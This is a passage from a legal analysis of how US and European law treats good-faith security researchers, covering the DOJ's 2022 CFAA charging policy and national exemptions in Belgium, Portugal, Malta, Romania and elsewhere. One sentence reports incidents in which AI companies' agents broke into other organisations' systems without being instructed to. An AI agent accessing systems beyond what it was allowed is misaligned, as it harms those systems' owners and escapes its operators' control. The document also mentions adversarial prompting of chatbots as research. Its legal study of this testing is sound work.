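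CISA's template also withholds permission for social engineering and "any other non-technical vulnerability testing". A researcher who sends an agency pairs of invented applications to measure bias is deceiving it without looking for a technical flaw, so the template offers that researcher little protection. Someone who types adversarial prompts into a chatbot on a listed website is better protected, at least when looking for a data leak. But the model may run on its developer's computers, and the template excludes connected services that the agency has not listed.

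Newer AI initiatives do not fill the gap. CISA has published a playbook that encourages AI developers and organisations that use their products to share information about incidents, but it does not give outsiders permission to test. The US government's Gold Eagle clearinghouse, launched in July 2026, handles software flaws found with the help of AI. *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, a note from the law firm Wiley, stresses that the clearinghouse does not replace traditional disclosure programmes.

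In November 2026, India's CERT-In issued guidelines for security audits of AI systems. The guidelines set four tiers of risk and do not relax standards for small firms whose systems are high-risk or critical. They do not state their legal basis, when they apply or what happens to organisations that ignore them, according to Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* (2026). An auditor hired by an organisation has its permission to test, but an uninvited researcher would still need the owner's permission to examine the same model.

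## The 2022 US policy against charging good-faith research

Researchers who test a system that no disclosure policy covers depend on prosecutors' discretion. Since 19 May 2022, the US Department of Justice has told federal prosecutors that they should decline to bring CFAA charges if the evidence shows that a person was doing good-faith security research. The instruction is in section 9-48.000 of the Justice Manual, the department's handbook for its own lawyers. This is only a non-prosecution policy, so a researcher who relies on it is trusting the department to follow it.

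### Years of talks and a borrowed definition

The department issued a charging policy in 2014, but the public saw it only in 2016, after a legal challenge to the CFAA, according to The Intercept's *Justice Department Releases Guidelines on Controversial Anti-Hacking Law* (2016). The 2022 policy replaced the 2014 one.

Leonard Bailey, former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's Criminal Division, described the policy's origins in a conference talk in August 2026. According to *How Hackers Helped the DOJ Protect Security Researchers* (2026), his account began with the felony prosecution of Aaron Swartz, an activist who had downloaded academic articles in bulk. Researchers and prosecutors then began to meet. At first people felt heard, but nothing changed. The meetings were followed by months of weekly calls about where research ends and crime begins.

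The Justice Department took its definition of good-faith research from copyright law. The head of the US Copyright Office had recommended the wording in October 2021 for an exemption that lets researchers bypass digital locks on software. That exemption comes up for renewal every three years, but the department copied the definition into its manual, so the policy does not lapse if the exemption does.

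When Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco announced the policy, she said the Justice Department had "never been interested in prosecuting good-faith computer security research as a crime". Morrison Foerster's *Justice Department Revises Cyber Crime Charging Policy to Shield Good-Faith Security Research* likewise says the policy put a longstanding informal position in writing. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* questions how much it would change the department's practice. If Monaco was right, the policy had few prosecutions to prevent, and its main benefit was to reassure researchers who had feared prosecution.

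### When research stops a charge

Under the Department of Justice's *9-48.000*, a federal prosecutor can charge an outsider with access "without authorization" only after establishing that nobody with the power to grant access had granted it "under any circumstances", that the person knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, and that prosecution would serve the department's goals of privacy and cybersecurity. The first condition could help people who test shared systems. If a contractor agreed to a test of a server it runs for an agency and the agency then complained, a defence lawyer could argue that somebody with authority had given permission.

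The knowledge requirement matters to testers whose AI agents stray beyond the intended systems. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), Bailey says he would not rely on the current CFAA to address the recent incidents in which AI companies' agents broke into other organisations without being instructed to. Elimu Kajunju, a privacy and cybersecurity lawyer, replied that a company can hardly plead ignorance after several such incidents. A prosecutor could make the same argument against a tester who released an agent again after it had strayed once.

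The instruction not to charge good-faith research is the last of eight factors prosecutors use to decide whether a case is worth bringing. They consider these factors when they expect to have enough evidence for a conviction. The instruction can therefore protect someone whose research did break the law, as WSGR Data Advisor's *DOJ Acknowledges Limits to the CFAA* (2022) points out.

The policy is best read as making good-faith research a sufficient reason not to charge someone, because the department wrote that prosecutors "should decline" such cases and told the public that prosecutors should not charge them. However, "should" is weaker than the "will not" that the department used elsewhere in the policy. The policy also lists research alongside other factors, including how sensitive the system is, whether national security is involved and how much need there is for deterrence. These could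 all weigh against someone who tested a government database, so a prosecutor might treat research as only one consideration among several.

Crowell & Moring's *DOJ's Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines* (2022) stresses that there must be evidence both that the person did good-faith research and that they intended to. The policy gives prosecutors no guidance on mixed evidence. Dated notes, a prompt report and a record of when the testing stopped may therefore decide whether a researcher benefits from the policy.

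### Four conditions and their hard cases

The US Justice Department defines good-faith research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability. The researcher must work in a way designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public, and must use the findings primarily to make that kind of device or service, or its users, safer.

The word "solely" has drawn the most criticism. EFF warned that it might exclude researchers who get paid, speak at a security conference or have some other secondary motive. A researcher who wants publicity could reasonably argue that "solely" describes the purpose of the access, and that wanting a reputation need not change that purpose. The findings need only "primarily" serve security, which leaves room for a conference talk. But Harley Geiger, then a policy director at the security company Rapid7, pointed out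 in 2022 that nobody had litigated the definition, according to README's *How far can 'good-faith' hacking go?*.

A consultant hired by the agency does not need the policy, because the agency has given permission. It is unclear whether the policy covers a consultant working for someone else, such as a rival supplier that wants the agency's contract. Even if the testing were careful and limited to security, the consultant would struggle to show that the results were used primarily for safety if the supplier kept them for its sales pitch. Reporting the flaw to the agency first would help.

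Asking for payment is riskier if it comes with a threat. The Justice Department's example of bad faith is a person who looks for security holes in order to extort the owners and calls it research. Foley & Lardner's *New DOJ CFAA Enforcement Policy Offers Solace* calls it a grey area when a researcher asks for payment the owner never offered and, if refused, takes the flaw to a security blogger. That conduct falls between extortion and an ordinary bug bounty. A researcher can reduce the risk by handing over the full details before mentioning money, so that the owner doesn't have to pay to get them.

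Suppose next that a journalist tests a federal portal, hoping to embarrass the cabinet secretary responsible for it. If she looks for a flaw, confirms it, tells the agency and publishes after the repair, she is doing security research, whatever her political motive. If she enters to read the secretary's files, she is not testing a flaw, however important the story, and the policy has no exception for journalism. If she finds the flaw through honest testing and then stays in the system to look for a story, only the testing would fit the definition.

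The policy covers only research into security flaws or vulnerabilities, so it excludes people who enter a system out of curiosity or to collect data for an unrelated study. It is unclear whether the policy also excludes people who look for bias in an AI model.

The meaning of "correction" is unclear too. In 1998 the hacker Max Butler wrote a worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer. It broke into servers through a known flaw and installed a repaired version of the faulty software. It also left him a way back in, so he plainly was not acting in good faith. README asked whether a worm that only made repairs would qualify. EFF's Andrew Crocker took "correction" to mean research for developing a patch. A tester who has found a fix for a government server would be much safer sending it to the agency than installing it.

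The harm condition concerns how the tester designed the work, so someone who sends one ordinary request and unexpectedly crashes an old server could still meet it. "Any harm" is a demanding standard, though, since opening a stranger's tax record invades that person's privacy even if the tester closes it at once. Downloading thousands of records to impress a reluctant official would be unlikely to meet the condition. On a shopping site, a tester can open two accounts and try to reach one from the other without risking customers' data. Many government systems tie an account to a legal identity and allow only one per person, which makes a harmless demonstration harder.

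The policy's definition of good-faith research does not require researchers to tell the system's owner about a flaw or wait for a repair before publishing it. A researcher who publishes immediately can argue that users needed a warning, but a prosecutor would ask how giving criminals a working attack made those users safer. Selling the flaw to someone who plans to exploit it would clearly not meet the definition. Coordinated disclosure is the best evidence that the findings primarily served security.

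### Contracts, terms of service and warning letters

The Supreme Court's *Van Buren* ruling left open whether a written rule alone can put part of a computer off limits. The Justice Department's 2022 policy partly answers this for its own prosecutors. They may charge a person with exceeding authorised access only if code or configuration divides the computer into areas and the person entered one they were barred from in all circumstances. A contract can still matter if it imposes such a ban, but prosecutors can't base a charge on a condition attached to otherwise permitted access, such as "for work purposes only".

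Under the policy, breaching a public website's terms of service cannot by itself justify a charge, even if the site requires registration, as long as anyone can register without staff approval. When the policy came out, the Department of Justice gave examples of conduct that would not be enough on its own, such as embellishing a dating profile, checking sports scores at work, or creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites.

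The policy's example of fictional accounts helps people who test automated services for discrimination by submitting applications from invented people. They don't have to show that they were doing security research, so they can avoid arguing over whether bias is a security flaw. The protection has gaps, since a benefits office may approve each account by hand, and the policy does not suspend other laws on giving false information to the government.

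The department gives using permission for one's own account to enter somebody else's as an example of a case that prosecutors may bring. Logging in and changing a number in the web address to see another person's file fits that example, so a tester who did this would need to meet the policy's four conditions for good-faith research. Arguing that the site let them through would not help, because under the policy a security measure can show that the user knew the area was closed even if it fails to keep them out.

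The department also treats any further access as unauthorised once a person has received and understood an unambiguous written demand from the owner to stop. EFF objected that this lets companies turn researchers and journalists they dislike into potential federal criminals. An agency could send the same letter to a critic. The department's position is also hard to reconcile with Judge Berzon's view in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* that such a letter cannot make access to a public web page unauthorised. The letter would matter more for sites that require an account.

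### Who checks the prosecutor

Before charging anyone under the CFAA, a federal prosecutor must consult the Computer Crime and Intellectual Property Section (CCIPS), the department's specialists in Washington. The department says this consultation should be "substantive". The consultation gives a second lawyer, who has no stake in the local dispute, a chance to recognise research that an agency has described as an attack. The manual states only that CCIPS "can consult" on whether particular conduct counts as good-faith research.

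Prosecutors can bring most charges against CCIPS's advice. If CCIPS recommends against a charge in writing and invokes the relevant paragraph of the policy, the prosecutor must inform the office of the Deputy Attorney General, the department's second-ranking official. If the charge is exceeding authorized access, the prosecutor also needs that office's approval. Outside testers who never had an account are the people most likely to need the policy, but they would more often be charged with access without authorization, which requires only notice to that office.

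The compulsory consultation with CCIPS also comes late. During an investigation, consulting a specialist in the local prosecutor's office is only "best practice", and the prosecutor may first take urgent steps to preserve evidence. Agents could therefore search a researcher's home before anyone asks CCIPS whether the case should be pursued.

### Limits of a promise

The policy ends with a statement that it creates no rights enforceable in a lawsuit against the United States. A researcher's lawyer can cite the four conditions to the prosecutor or to CCIPS, but cannot use the policy to get the case dismissed by a judge. The department can also withdraw the policy at any time without a vote in Congress.

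The policy also does not bind anyone outside the Justice Department. It would not have protected Josh Renaud, the Missouri reporter, because he was threatened with prosecution under state law, or David Leroy Ross, because the city of Columbus sued him in civil court. The CFAA also allows private lawsuits. A researcher in Ohio who tests an Indian ministry's website may satisfy every condition of the policy and still break Indian law, which Indian police would enforce.

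EFF wanted the law to state clearly that a person commits the offence only by defeating a technical restriction. In *Rebooting the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2025), EFF was still describing the policy as only an agreement to exercise restraint and asking Congress for reform.

The first argument for the policy is speed, since it took effect on the day it was announced. Geiger called it "a pretty balanced change" by a department doing what it could without Congress. Whittaker (2026) reported in *The top highlights from Black Hat, Def Con, and BSides Las Vegas* that by August 2026 Bailey had concluded that the CFAA was unlikely to change any time soon. Without the policy, researchers would still have been waiting for a statute four years later.

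A broad definition can also cover methods that no legislator has thought of, and the department could extend it to new kinds of testing by editing the web page where it is published.

The policy may also restrain agencies, because an official who wants the FBI to pursue a researcher who has embarrassed the agency now has to consider a published standard that the researcher may meet. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) cites the policy as an example of how a government could protect people who probe AI models by issuing a policy statement, without new legislation.

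It is harder to say whether researchers feel safer. *Running With Scissors* (2026), the blog of the disclosure project disclose.io, describes a study of researchers' experiences of legal risk, in which Sunoo Park and Daniel R. Thomas found that overbroad hacking laws discourage good-faith work. This suggests the policy has not removed researchers' fear of legal action, but it does not show how much greater that fear would have been without the policy.

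### The policy in late 2026

The policy was still in the Justice Manual in 2026. A copy from May 2026 has the same instruction on research as the original and the same update date, May 2022. On 2 October, Johnson quoted the section as the department's current position. The department has labelled its 2022 press release as archived, but that label does not apply to the manual.

No published court ruling or announced decision not to prosecute appears to be based on the policy's instruction on good-faith research. This is weak evidence of how often prosecutors use the instruction, because they seldom explain why they did not charge someone.

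The prosecution of journalist Tim Burke has raised the most questions about the wider policy. FBI agents searched his home and office in Florida in May 2023, after he obtained unaired Fox News footage from a streaming site. In February 2024, prosecutors charged him with 14 felonies, including six counts of accessing a protected computer without authorization. They say he used "compromised credentials". According to Tuccille, in *Feds Target Journalist Tim Burke With Law Intended for Hackers*, Burke's lawyers say that the owner of a demonstration login had posted it online, and that the site gave every user the addresses of live streams, which anyone could then open without logging in.

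Crocker questioned whether the charges were consistent with the 2022 policy. The defence could argue that someone with authority had opened the site to Burke by publishing the login, which would mean he had permission in some circumstances. The policy's instruction not to charge good-faith research helps him much less, because he was looking for newsworthy footage, not a security flaw.

A judge dismissed the wiretapping charges in September 2025, and the department dropped its appeal a year later (Freedom of the Press Foundation, 2026). On 8 October 2026, prosecutors obtained a new 13-count indictment that revived most of the wiretapping charges and kept the computer-fraud ones. The trial was set for 7 December, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. A ruling on the demonstration login could affect every tester who finds a working password on a public page. Burke has already spent more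 than three years under investigation or indictment, and the FBI still holds many of his devices.

### Attempts to change the statute

No bill to make the research policy a statutory exemption seems to have been moving through Congress in late 2026. The Cyber Conspiracy Modernization Act, proposed by Senators Mike Rounds and Kirsten Gillibrand, would instead amend the CFAA to add specific penalties for conspiracy and increase existing punishments. According to Security Magazine, a commentator speaking for the bug bounty company Bugcrowd urged researchers to ask their senators for an exemption in that bill and suggested the department's policy as one possible model.

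US policymakers have shown more interest in letting private companies attack foreign criminals than in protecting good-faith researchers. A presidential memorandum of 12 August 2026 directs the government to authorise vetted companies to spy on and disrupt foreign hacking groups under federal oversight, according to Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to 'Hack Back'* (2026). *Lee Bill Authorizes American Hackers to Fight Foreign Cyberattacks*, from Senator Mike Lee's office, describes a bill that would also enlist private operators against foreign attackers. Neither measure helps an independent researcher who wants to test an American agency's website, and *Policy Pulse* notes that the memorandum does not change the CFAA.

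The House of Representatives approved one modest provision in July 2026, as part of its annual defence bill. It would require regulators to update procurement rules so that many federal contractors can receive reports of possible vulnerabilities in the government systems they run. In August the Senate's version of the bill had no equivalent, and a nearly identical provision had failed in an earlier year. If the 2026 provision became law, it would help researchers to report a flaw in a contractor's system but would not give them permission to look for one.

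## European exemptions for security researchers

In Belgium, Malta, Portugal and Romania, researchers who enter a system without the owner's permission commit no punishable offence if they meet certain statutory conditions. This protects researchers more than the US charging policy, under which the access is still an offence but prosecutors are advised not to charge it. EU law encourages such exemptions but does not require them, so a test that is lawful on a Belgian ministry's website could lead to a conviction in Germany.

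### What EU law requires

The EU's NIS2 Directive, adopted in 2022, sets cybersecurity rules for important organisations, including many public bodies. Article 12 requires each member state to choose one of its computer emergency teams as coordinator for vulnerability disclosure. The coordinator puts the person who found a flaw in touch with whoever can repair it, helps them agree on a publication date, and must accept anonymous reports. These duties begin only after someone has found a flaw, and Article 12 does not make it lawful to look for one.

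Recital 60 of the directive states that researchers may face criminal and civil liability, and encourages states to adopt guidelines against prosecuting them and to exempt them from civil liability. But a researcher cannot use a recital as a defence in court (Curelariu, 2026, *Romania in the European and international governance of coordinated vulnerability disclosure*).

A researcher's legal exposure still depends on national criminal law. According to Curelariu, 17 member states told ENISA, for a study published in 2022, that criminal law was the most pressing legal obstacle to coordinated disclosure. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy found that, of the first 19 member states to write the NIS2 directive into national law, only Belgium, Malta and Portugal had included explicit protection for researchers. Lithuania had adopted an exemption in 2021, and Romania added one in 2026.

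According to the European Commission's 2017 survey, Belgium, Malta, Portugal and Romania could treat access to a system as an offence even if the person had not bypassed a security barrier. Testers in those countries therefore need an exemption more than testers in countries where the offence requires bypassing a barrier, such as Spain.

### Five national solutions

The table compares the four exemptions with the Dutch system, in which prosecutors follow published guidance but the offence has no exception for researchers.

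| Country | Purpose | Proportionality | Reporting deadline | Data | Publication | Civil liability | Public bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | No intent to defraud or harm | Only what is necessary and proportionate | 24 hours; full report within 72 | Only what is needed to verify and report the flaw | With the cybersecurity centre's agreement | Possibly covered | Covered, but police, intelligence services, courts and some others require a prior agreement |
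| Malta | Coordinated disclosure | Left to national policy | Left to national policy | Left to national policy | Left to national policy | Outside the exemption | Unclear |
| Portugal | Solely to find flaws and improve security, without extra profit | Only what is necessary, without disruption | Immediately | Confidential; delete within 10 days of the repair | Unclear | Outside the exemption | Unclear |
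| Romania | Good faith, solely to improve security | A list of banned methods | 48 hours | No unauthorised opening or copying of files, and no changes | With the cybersecurity agency's agreement | Outside the exemption | Defence, police, security bodies, the foreign ministry and classified systems excluded |
| Netherlands | Prosecutors weigh the public interest | Prosecutors ask whether a milder method would have worked | Promptly | No unnecessary viewing or copying | Irresponsible publication counts against the researcher | No exemption | Central government accepts reports |

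Belgium has the most developed exemption. It introduced the exemption in February 2023 as part of a law on whistleblowers, and the rules are now in Articles 22 and 23 of the NIS2 law of 26 April 2024. The exemption applies even if the system's owner has not consented to the testing and has no disclosure policy. Parewyck (2025), in *Protecting Ethical Hackers Under Belgian Law*, adds that it also applies when NIS2 does not cover the owner. It covers intrusion, data interception and breaches of professional secrecy.

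One lawyer, Curelariu, writes that the Belgian exemption can protect researchers under civil as well as criminal law, while another, Parewyck, mentions only criminal prosecution. A Belgian researcher would be unwise to rely on the broader reading if a contractor threatened to sue for the cost of an investigation.

Portugal's exemption for security researchers is in Article 8.º-A of its cybercrime law. ThaiCERT's *Portugal amends cybercrime law, allowing security researchers to legally test systems* (2025) translates the article's title as "Acts Not Considered Offenses Due to Public Interest in Cybersecurity". Decree-Law 125/2025 added the article, with effect from 3 April 2026 according to CIBERIA's *New Cybersecurity Law in Portugal*. Researchers must report at once to the system's owner, to anyone responsible for the personal data involved, and to the national cybersecurity centre. According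 to CyberMaterial, they also may not gain financially beyond their normal professional pay. This rule clearly excludes a person who demands money for the details of a flaw, but it is less clear whether it excludes a student with no professional pay who accepts a reward that the owner offers.

The Portuguese article also bans certain techniques, including phishing, malware and password theft. A tester who logs in with a password found in a web page's public code could plausibly argue they had not stolen it, but reporting the password without using it would avoid the dispute.

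Malta changed its law after a case that embarrassed the government. In October 2022, computer science students and a lecturer found flaws in a scheduling app used by many Maltese students and reported them to its developers. The authorities charged the students and lecturer under the country's computer misuse law, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, and the students later received a presidential pardon. Under Article 13(7) of a 2025 order, researchers who take part in coordinated disclosure do not violate Article 337C of the criminal code, which forbids unauthorised access.

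Malta's detailed procedures are in a separate national policy. This policy encourages organisations to adopt and register their own disclosure policies, according to ENISA's *CVD Policy*, an overview of national disclosure rules. Before testing a Maltese agency that has no registered policy, a researcher should check whether the exemption still applies.

### Romania's new exemption

Romania's law protecting ethical hackers is very probably in force. The Senate rejected the bill in April 2026, but the Chamber of Deputies had the final say, and Parliament sent the law to the president in June. Agerpres' *Prună (USR): Legea pentru protejarea hackerilor etici, promulgată* (2026) reported on 6 July that the president had signed it as Law 123/2026. Under the constitution, a law takes effect three days after its publication in the official gazette unless it sets a later date.

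The exemption depends on conditions already set out in Article 36 of a 2024 emergency ordinance on cybersecurity. Researchers must act in good faith and solely to improve security, and must report a flaw within 48 hours of identifying it. They may not open or copy the contents of files without authorisation, change data, guess passwords by brute force, deceive staff, use malware or interrupt a service. They need the consent of the National Cyber Security Directorate (DNSC) to publish.

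These conditions make some ordinary tests very difficult. Suppose a researcher changes a number in a web address to see whether a tax portal will show another person's file. If the flaw is real, the file appears, and a prosecutor can say the researcher opened it without authorisation. Testing with two accounts whose owners have both agreed would avoid this, but a researcher may not know a second taxpayer willing to help.

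Article 36 also requires research to comply with "applicable law". That phrase could defeat the purpose of the exemption, because researchers need the exemption only for acts that the criminal code would otherwise forbid. A court should probably read the phrase as referring to other laws, such as data protection law, since the exemption would otherwise have almost no effect. Clause 7 of CERT-In's policy in India raises a similar problem, but Romania has a later statute that shows what its parliament wanted.

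The exemption covers simple unauthorised access, access to systems with special restrictions, interception and unauthorised transfer of data. It does not cover access to obtain data, which is a more serious form of the offence. It also does not mention attempts, which, as Curelariu notes, leaves failed tests in doubt. A researcher who tries a suspected flaw and gets in may be exempt, while one who finds that the system is secure could still be charged with attempted access. Lithuania's law avoids this problem more easily because it protects the research activity, which may include limited tests that fail.

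Romanian legislators are also considering paid testing of public systems. Agerpres' *Senat* (2026) reported that on 2 November the Senate passed a bill that would let DNSC run programmes that reward people for finding flaws in public bodies' networks. Everyone with the right to authorise testing of a system would have to agree in writing before DNSC could include it. This requirement would remove the doubt about who can permit tests of a shared system, but one contractor could keep a whole website out of a programme by refusing. The Chamber of Deputies still has to decide on the bill.

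### Dutch prosecutors' discretion

The Netherlands has had a national disclosure policy and guidance from its prosecution service since 2013. Under the guidance, prosecutors consider whether the research served the public, whether a less intrusive method would have been enough, and whether the researcher went further than necessary. They also consider what the researcher did after finding the flaw, and someone who reports it promptly and cooperates is in a much better position than someone who copies a database or demands payment.

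In a 2013 case, a Dutch court convicted the politician Henk Krol and fined him €750 after he used another person's login to enter a medical laboratory's system and showed a broadcaster that patients' records were exposed. The court accepted that revealing the problem served the public interest, but found that he had gone further than he needed to. He had looked at and printed several patients' records, and had given the laboratory little time to respond before he went to the media.

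Like the American policy, the Dutch guidance does not make the access lawful, but it has a long record and a government office takes part in the process. According to ENISA, researchers can report flaws in central-government systems to the National Cyber Security Centre, which replies within three days, accepts pseudonyms and steps in if a system's owner does not respond. The Dutch law that implements NIS2 took effect on 15 August 2026 and made the centre the national response team. ENISA mentions no exemption for researchers in that law.

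### A Belgian test, hour by hour

Suppose a researcher in Ghent has an account on a Belgian transport ministry website that shows citizens their vehicle permits. She suspects that the site does not check who is asking to see a permit.

- Monday, 9:30. She checks whether the ministry is one of the bodies that require an agreement before testing, and whether it has a disclosure policy. In this example, the answer to both is no.
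- Monday, 10:00. She changes one digit in the web address and sees a stranger's permit. She has now discovered a vulnerability, so the deadlines start to run. She closes the page and writes down the time, the address and what she did.
- Tuesday, 10:00. By now she must have sent a short notification to both the ministry and the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium (CCB), which includes the national response team.
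- Thursday, 10:00. By now she must have sent both of them a full report. It is safest to count the 72 hours from the discovery and not from the first notification, and to include nights and holidays.
- The following weeks. The ministry repairs the site, and she answers its questions without testing further on her own.
- Publication. She asks the CCB for its agreement and publishes her account only after receiving it. Parewyck's list of conditions simply forbids public disclosure, but Curelariu, citing the CCB, reports that the centre can approve it.

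She must meet every condition, so she could lose the protection by failing just one. If she tells only the ministry on Monday and writes to the CCB on Wednesday, she has missed the first deadline. If she runs a script through 500 permit numbers to show how serious the problem is, she has probably gone beyond what was necessary, because one record had already proved the flaw. If she posts on Monday afternoon that the ministry's permits are open to everyone, she has disclosed the vulnerability without agreement, even if she leaves out the web address.

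Asking for money is also risky. Parewyck argues that a researcher who demands payment from an organisation without a reward programme has probably gone beyond what the law protects. Withholding details until a ministry pays would be worse, because it would breach the duty to report fully and suggest an intent to harm.

The exemption protects a researcher's access to a system only if she also meets every other condition, including reporting on time. If she accesses a system on Monday and misses a required email on Tuesday, she can be prosecuted for Monday's access, even though it harmed nobody and the delay did not make it more intrusive. Prosecutors might well ignore a delay of an hour, but she would then be relying on their discretion, which the exemption was meant to make unnecessary.

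The result might be different if the ministry had published a disclosure policy. According to Parewyck, the CCB considers that a researcher who stays within such a policy does not need to notify the centre, but Parewyck advises doing so when in doubt. This is sensible, because a researcher who has misread the policy can then rely on the statutory exemption.

If she had instead found a password in the page's public code, she would have to decide whether logging in was necessary, which the law does not settle. She could argue that only a login shows whether the password works. A prosecutor could answer that the ministry could have checked this itself within minutes of receiving her report.

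### Germany

Germany has no exemption for security researchers, although its access offence is narrower than Belgium's or Romania's. Section 202a of the criminal code punishes people who obtain data by overcoming its special protection against unauthorised access. The maximum sentence is three years in prison.

A researcher's legal exposure can depend heavily on whether the data they accessed was protected. In 2021 the researcher Lilith Wittmann found that a campaign app used by Germany's CDU party exposed the personal data of its campaign workers and of people they had visited. The party filed a criminal complaint and later apologised. Prosecutors closed the case because the data had no protection for her to overcome.

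In the other case, a freelance programmer looking into a technical fault for a client found a password in Modern Solution's software. He used it to open a database that held information on about 700,000 people, and then reported the problem. The local court in Jülich at first refused to try him because it considered the data inadequately protected, but a higher court in Aachen ordered a trial. The Jülich court fined him €3,000 in January 2024, and the Aachen court upheld the conviction that November. Prosecutors would probably cite this case against a tester who logged in to a German agency's website with a password from its public code.

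In November 2024 Germany's justice ministry proposed that access to a computer system should not count as unauthorised if the person intended to find a vulnerability and report it to the operator, the manufacturer or the federal cybersecurity office, and the access was necessary to find it. The draft set no reporting deadline in hours and did not require approval for publication, so it would have been simpler to follow than the Belgian law. The governing coalition collapsed within days, and the draft never reached a vote. In 2025 the parties that formed the next government promised to give security research legal certainty while preventing abuse.

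That promise does not appear to have led to an exemption by late 2026. Germany had already implemented NIS2 when the Center for Cybersecurity Policy counted only three implementing states with explicit protection for researchers. ENISA's overview describes a German guideline on coordinated disclosure and a portal for anonymous reports, but neither changes section 202a.

### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom is no longer bound by EU law, and its Computer Misuse Act 1990 has no defence for people who test systems in the public interest. The Act makes it an offence to use a computer intending to access programs or data that the person knows they are not authorised to access. A good motive affects the sentence and the decision to prosecute, but does not make the access lawful.

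In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, announced that the government was looking at a statutory defence for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities, provided they met certain safeguards. HackerOne's *A Safer Future for Security Research* described both the British and Portuguese reforms as important steps, although Portugal had published a law and Britain had only announced an intention. It is unclear how far the British plan had advanced by late 2026, and researchers will not have the defence until Parliament changes the Act.

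An exemption that the prosecution has to disprove would protect researchers better than a defence. A defence usually comes into play after the prosecution has shown that an offence took place. If the accused also has to prove that they met the safeguards, gaps in their notes could lead to a conviction.

### Could criminals hide behind an exemption?

Romania's justice ministry objected that the first version of the bill might decriminalise computer offences too broadly. That version covered nearly all the computer offences in the criminal code, including damaging data and disrupting systems. Parliament narrowed the list of offences. According to Agerpres, the sponsors of the final law say it does not protect people who steal or leak data, interrupt services or exploit a flaw for their own benefit.

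Reporting deadlines make an exemption hard for a thief to use, because someone who wants to sell a ministry's database has little reason to tell the ministry and the national cybersecurity authority about the intrusion the next day. The deadlines are a weaker safeguard in the first hours after an intrusion. A thief caught 20 hours after entering a Belgian system could claim to have been about to report it. Investigators would then have to look at what the person did inside the system, and a large download or a hidden way back in would be strong evidence against them.

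Someone could also report one flaw honestly and exploit another. The exemptions don't prevent the exploitation, but they don't protect it either, because each covers only acts that meet its conditions. The bigger problem may be that police have to spend time on false claims that an act was research.

There is little evidence either that exemptions shelter criminals or that they bring in many more reports. ENISA's overview compares national policies but doesn't give the number of reports received or abuses found. Curelariu recommends that DNSC publish annual figures on reports, repair times and the reasons for closing cases. To help settle the argument, these figures should also include prosecutions in which the accused claimed the exemption and lost.

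According to Curelariu, ENISA has warned that organisations without enough trained staff may receive more vulnerability reports than they can handle. A town hall with one computer technician, for example, could learn about ten flaws and repair only two. The other eight would exist whether or not anybody reported them, so the risk of overload is a better argument for helping small public bodies than for prosecuting researchers who report flaws.

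### How much testing is proportionate?

Belgium's proportionality test is deliberately vague because legislators cannot list every system and flaw. One record may be enough to prove that a website shows strangers' files. Other faults appear only in some cases, and a researcher may need several attempts to rule out coincidence. A fixed limit of one record would stop tests for these faults too early.

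Researchers still bear the risk of this vagueness, because they must judge what is necessary during the test and a court may not rule on it until years later. Krol was convicted even though the court accepted his purpose, because it found that he had gone too far. Romania's list of banned methods is easier to understand, but its ban on opening files without authorisation could rule out the least a researcher must do to prove a common flaw.

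Curelariu suggests that the Romanian authorities publish guidance with examples that distinguish trying to defeat a working safeguard from using a minimal test to show that a safeguard is ineffective. The guidance could also specify when the 48-hour reporting period begins. Curelariu proposes starting it once the researcher has reasonably confirmed the flaw, and allowing further details later. A researcher may notice something odd on Monday but not confirm until Thursday that it is a vulnerability, and starting the period on Monday would lead to hasty, incomplete reports.

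### State control over publication

The Belgian and Romanian rules on publication are hardest to defend when the flawed system belongs to the state. The CCB answers to the Belgian prime minister, so if it refuses to let a researcher describe a flaw in a ministry's website, one part of the government is deciding what the public may learn about another. Romania's Article 36 sets no limit on how long DNSC can withhold its agreement, and Curelariu warns that coordination could become an indefinite embargo.

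Supporters of these rules can argue that publishing a working attack before the flaw is fixed endangers the citizens whose records are exposed. The coordinator can also see risks that a researcher cannot, such as the same flaw in twenty other agencies. The rules do not by themselves make publication a crime. A researcher who publishes without agreement loses the exemption for accessing the system, but someone who learned of the flaw lawfully, for instance from a public page, does not need the exemption.

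These answers justify a delay, but not an indefinite one. Josh Renaud's newspaper in Missouri held its story only until the data was offline. Under a rule like Romania's, a reporter who needed the exemption would also have had to wait for an official's consent, perhaps from the same government that was calling him a hacker. Curelariu proposes a standard period for repairs and a right to have a refusal reviewed. With these changes, the rule would still prevent premature publication, but officials would find it harder to bury an embarrassing report.

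### Testing a server in another country

A national exemption protects a researcher from prosecution only in the country that enacted it. Parewyck warns that Belgian researchers may face foreign law if they work from abroad, or if the organisation they test or its servers are based abroad. Server location is difficult to check because a public body may rent servers in another country without saying so on its website.

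More than one state can have jurisdiction over the same case, because Directive 2013/40 requires a member state to take jurisdiction if either the offender or the computer was on its territory.

Suppose a student in Bucharest tests the website of a Portuguese city, which runs on a server in Frankfurt. To qualify for the Romanian exemption, she must report within 48 hours, avoid opening files and get DNSC's consent before she publishes. For the Portuguese one, she must immediately tell the city, anyone else responsible for the data, and the Portuguese cybersecurity centre. She could satisfy both by following the stricter rule on each point. That would not help her in Germany if she had got past a password, because German law has no such exemption.

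Germany could then ask Romania to surrender her under a European arrest warrant. Romania could not refuse merely because its own law would not punish the act, since that ground is unavailable for computer crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years in the requesting state, and Section 202a carries a three-year maximum. Romania could still refuse because she acted on Romanian territory, and German prosecutors are unlikely to seek a warrant over a harmless test that she reported herself. She would therefore still face a small risk even if she obeyed Romanian law.

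The EU rule against trying a person twice for the same act may not help the researcher either. A final acquittal in Romania would normally prevent a second trial in Germany. But if the exemption works as intended, Romanian prosecutors never bring a case, so she has no final judgment to show a German court.

Governments currently cooperate more on flaws than on the treatment of the people who find them. The Romanian Government's emergency ordinance, *OUG 155 2024* (2024), directs DNSC to work with other national coordinators on vulnerabilities that could have significant cross-border effects. DNSC can therefore pass the student's report to its Portuguese and German counterparts, but it cannot promise her that a German prosecutor will not take action against her.

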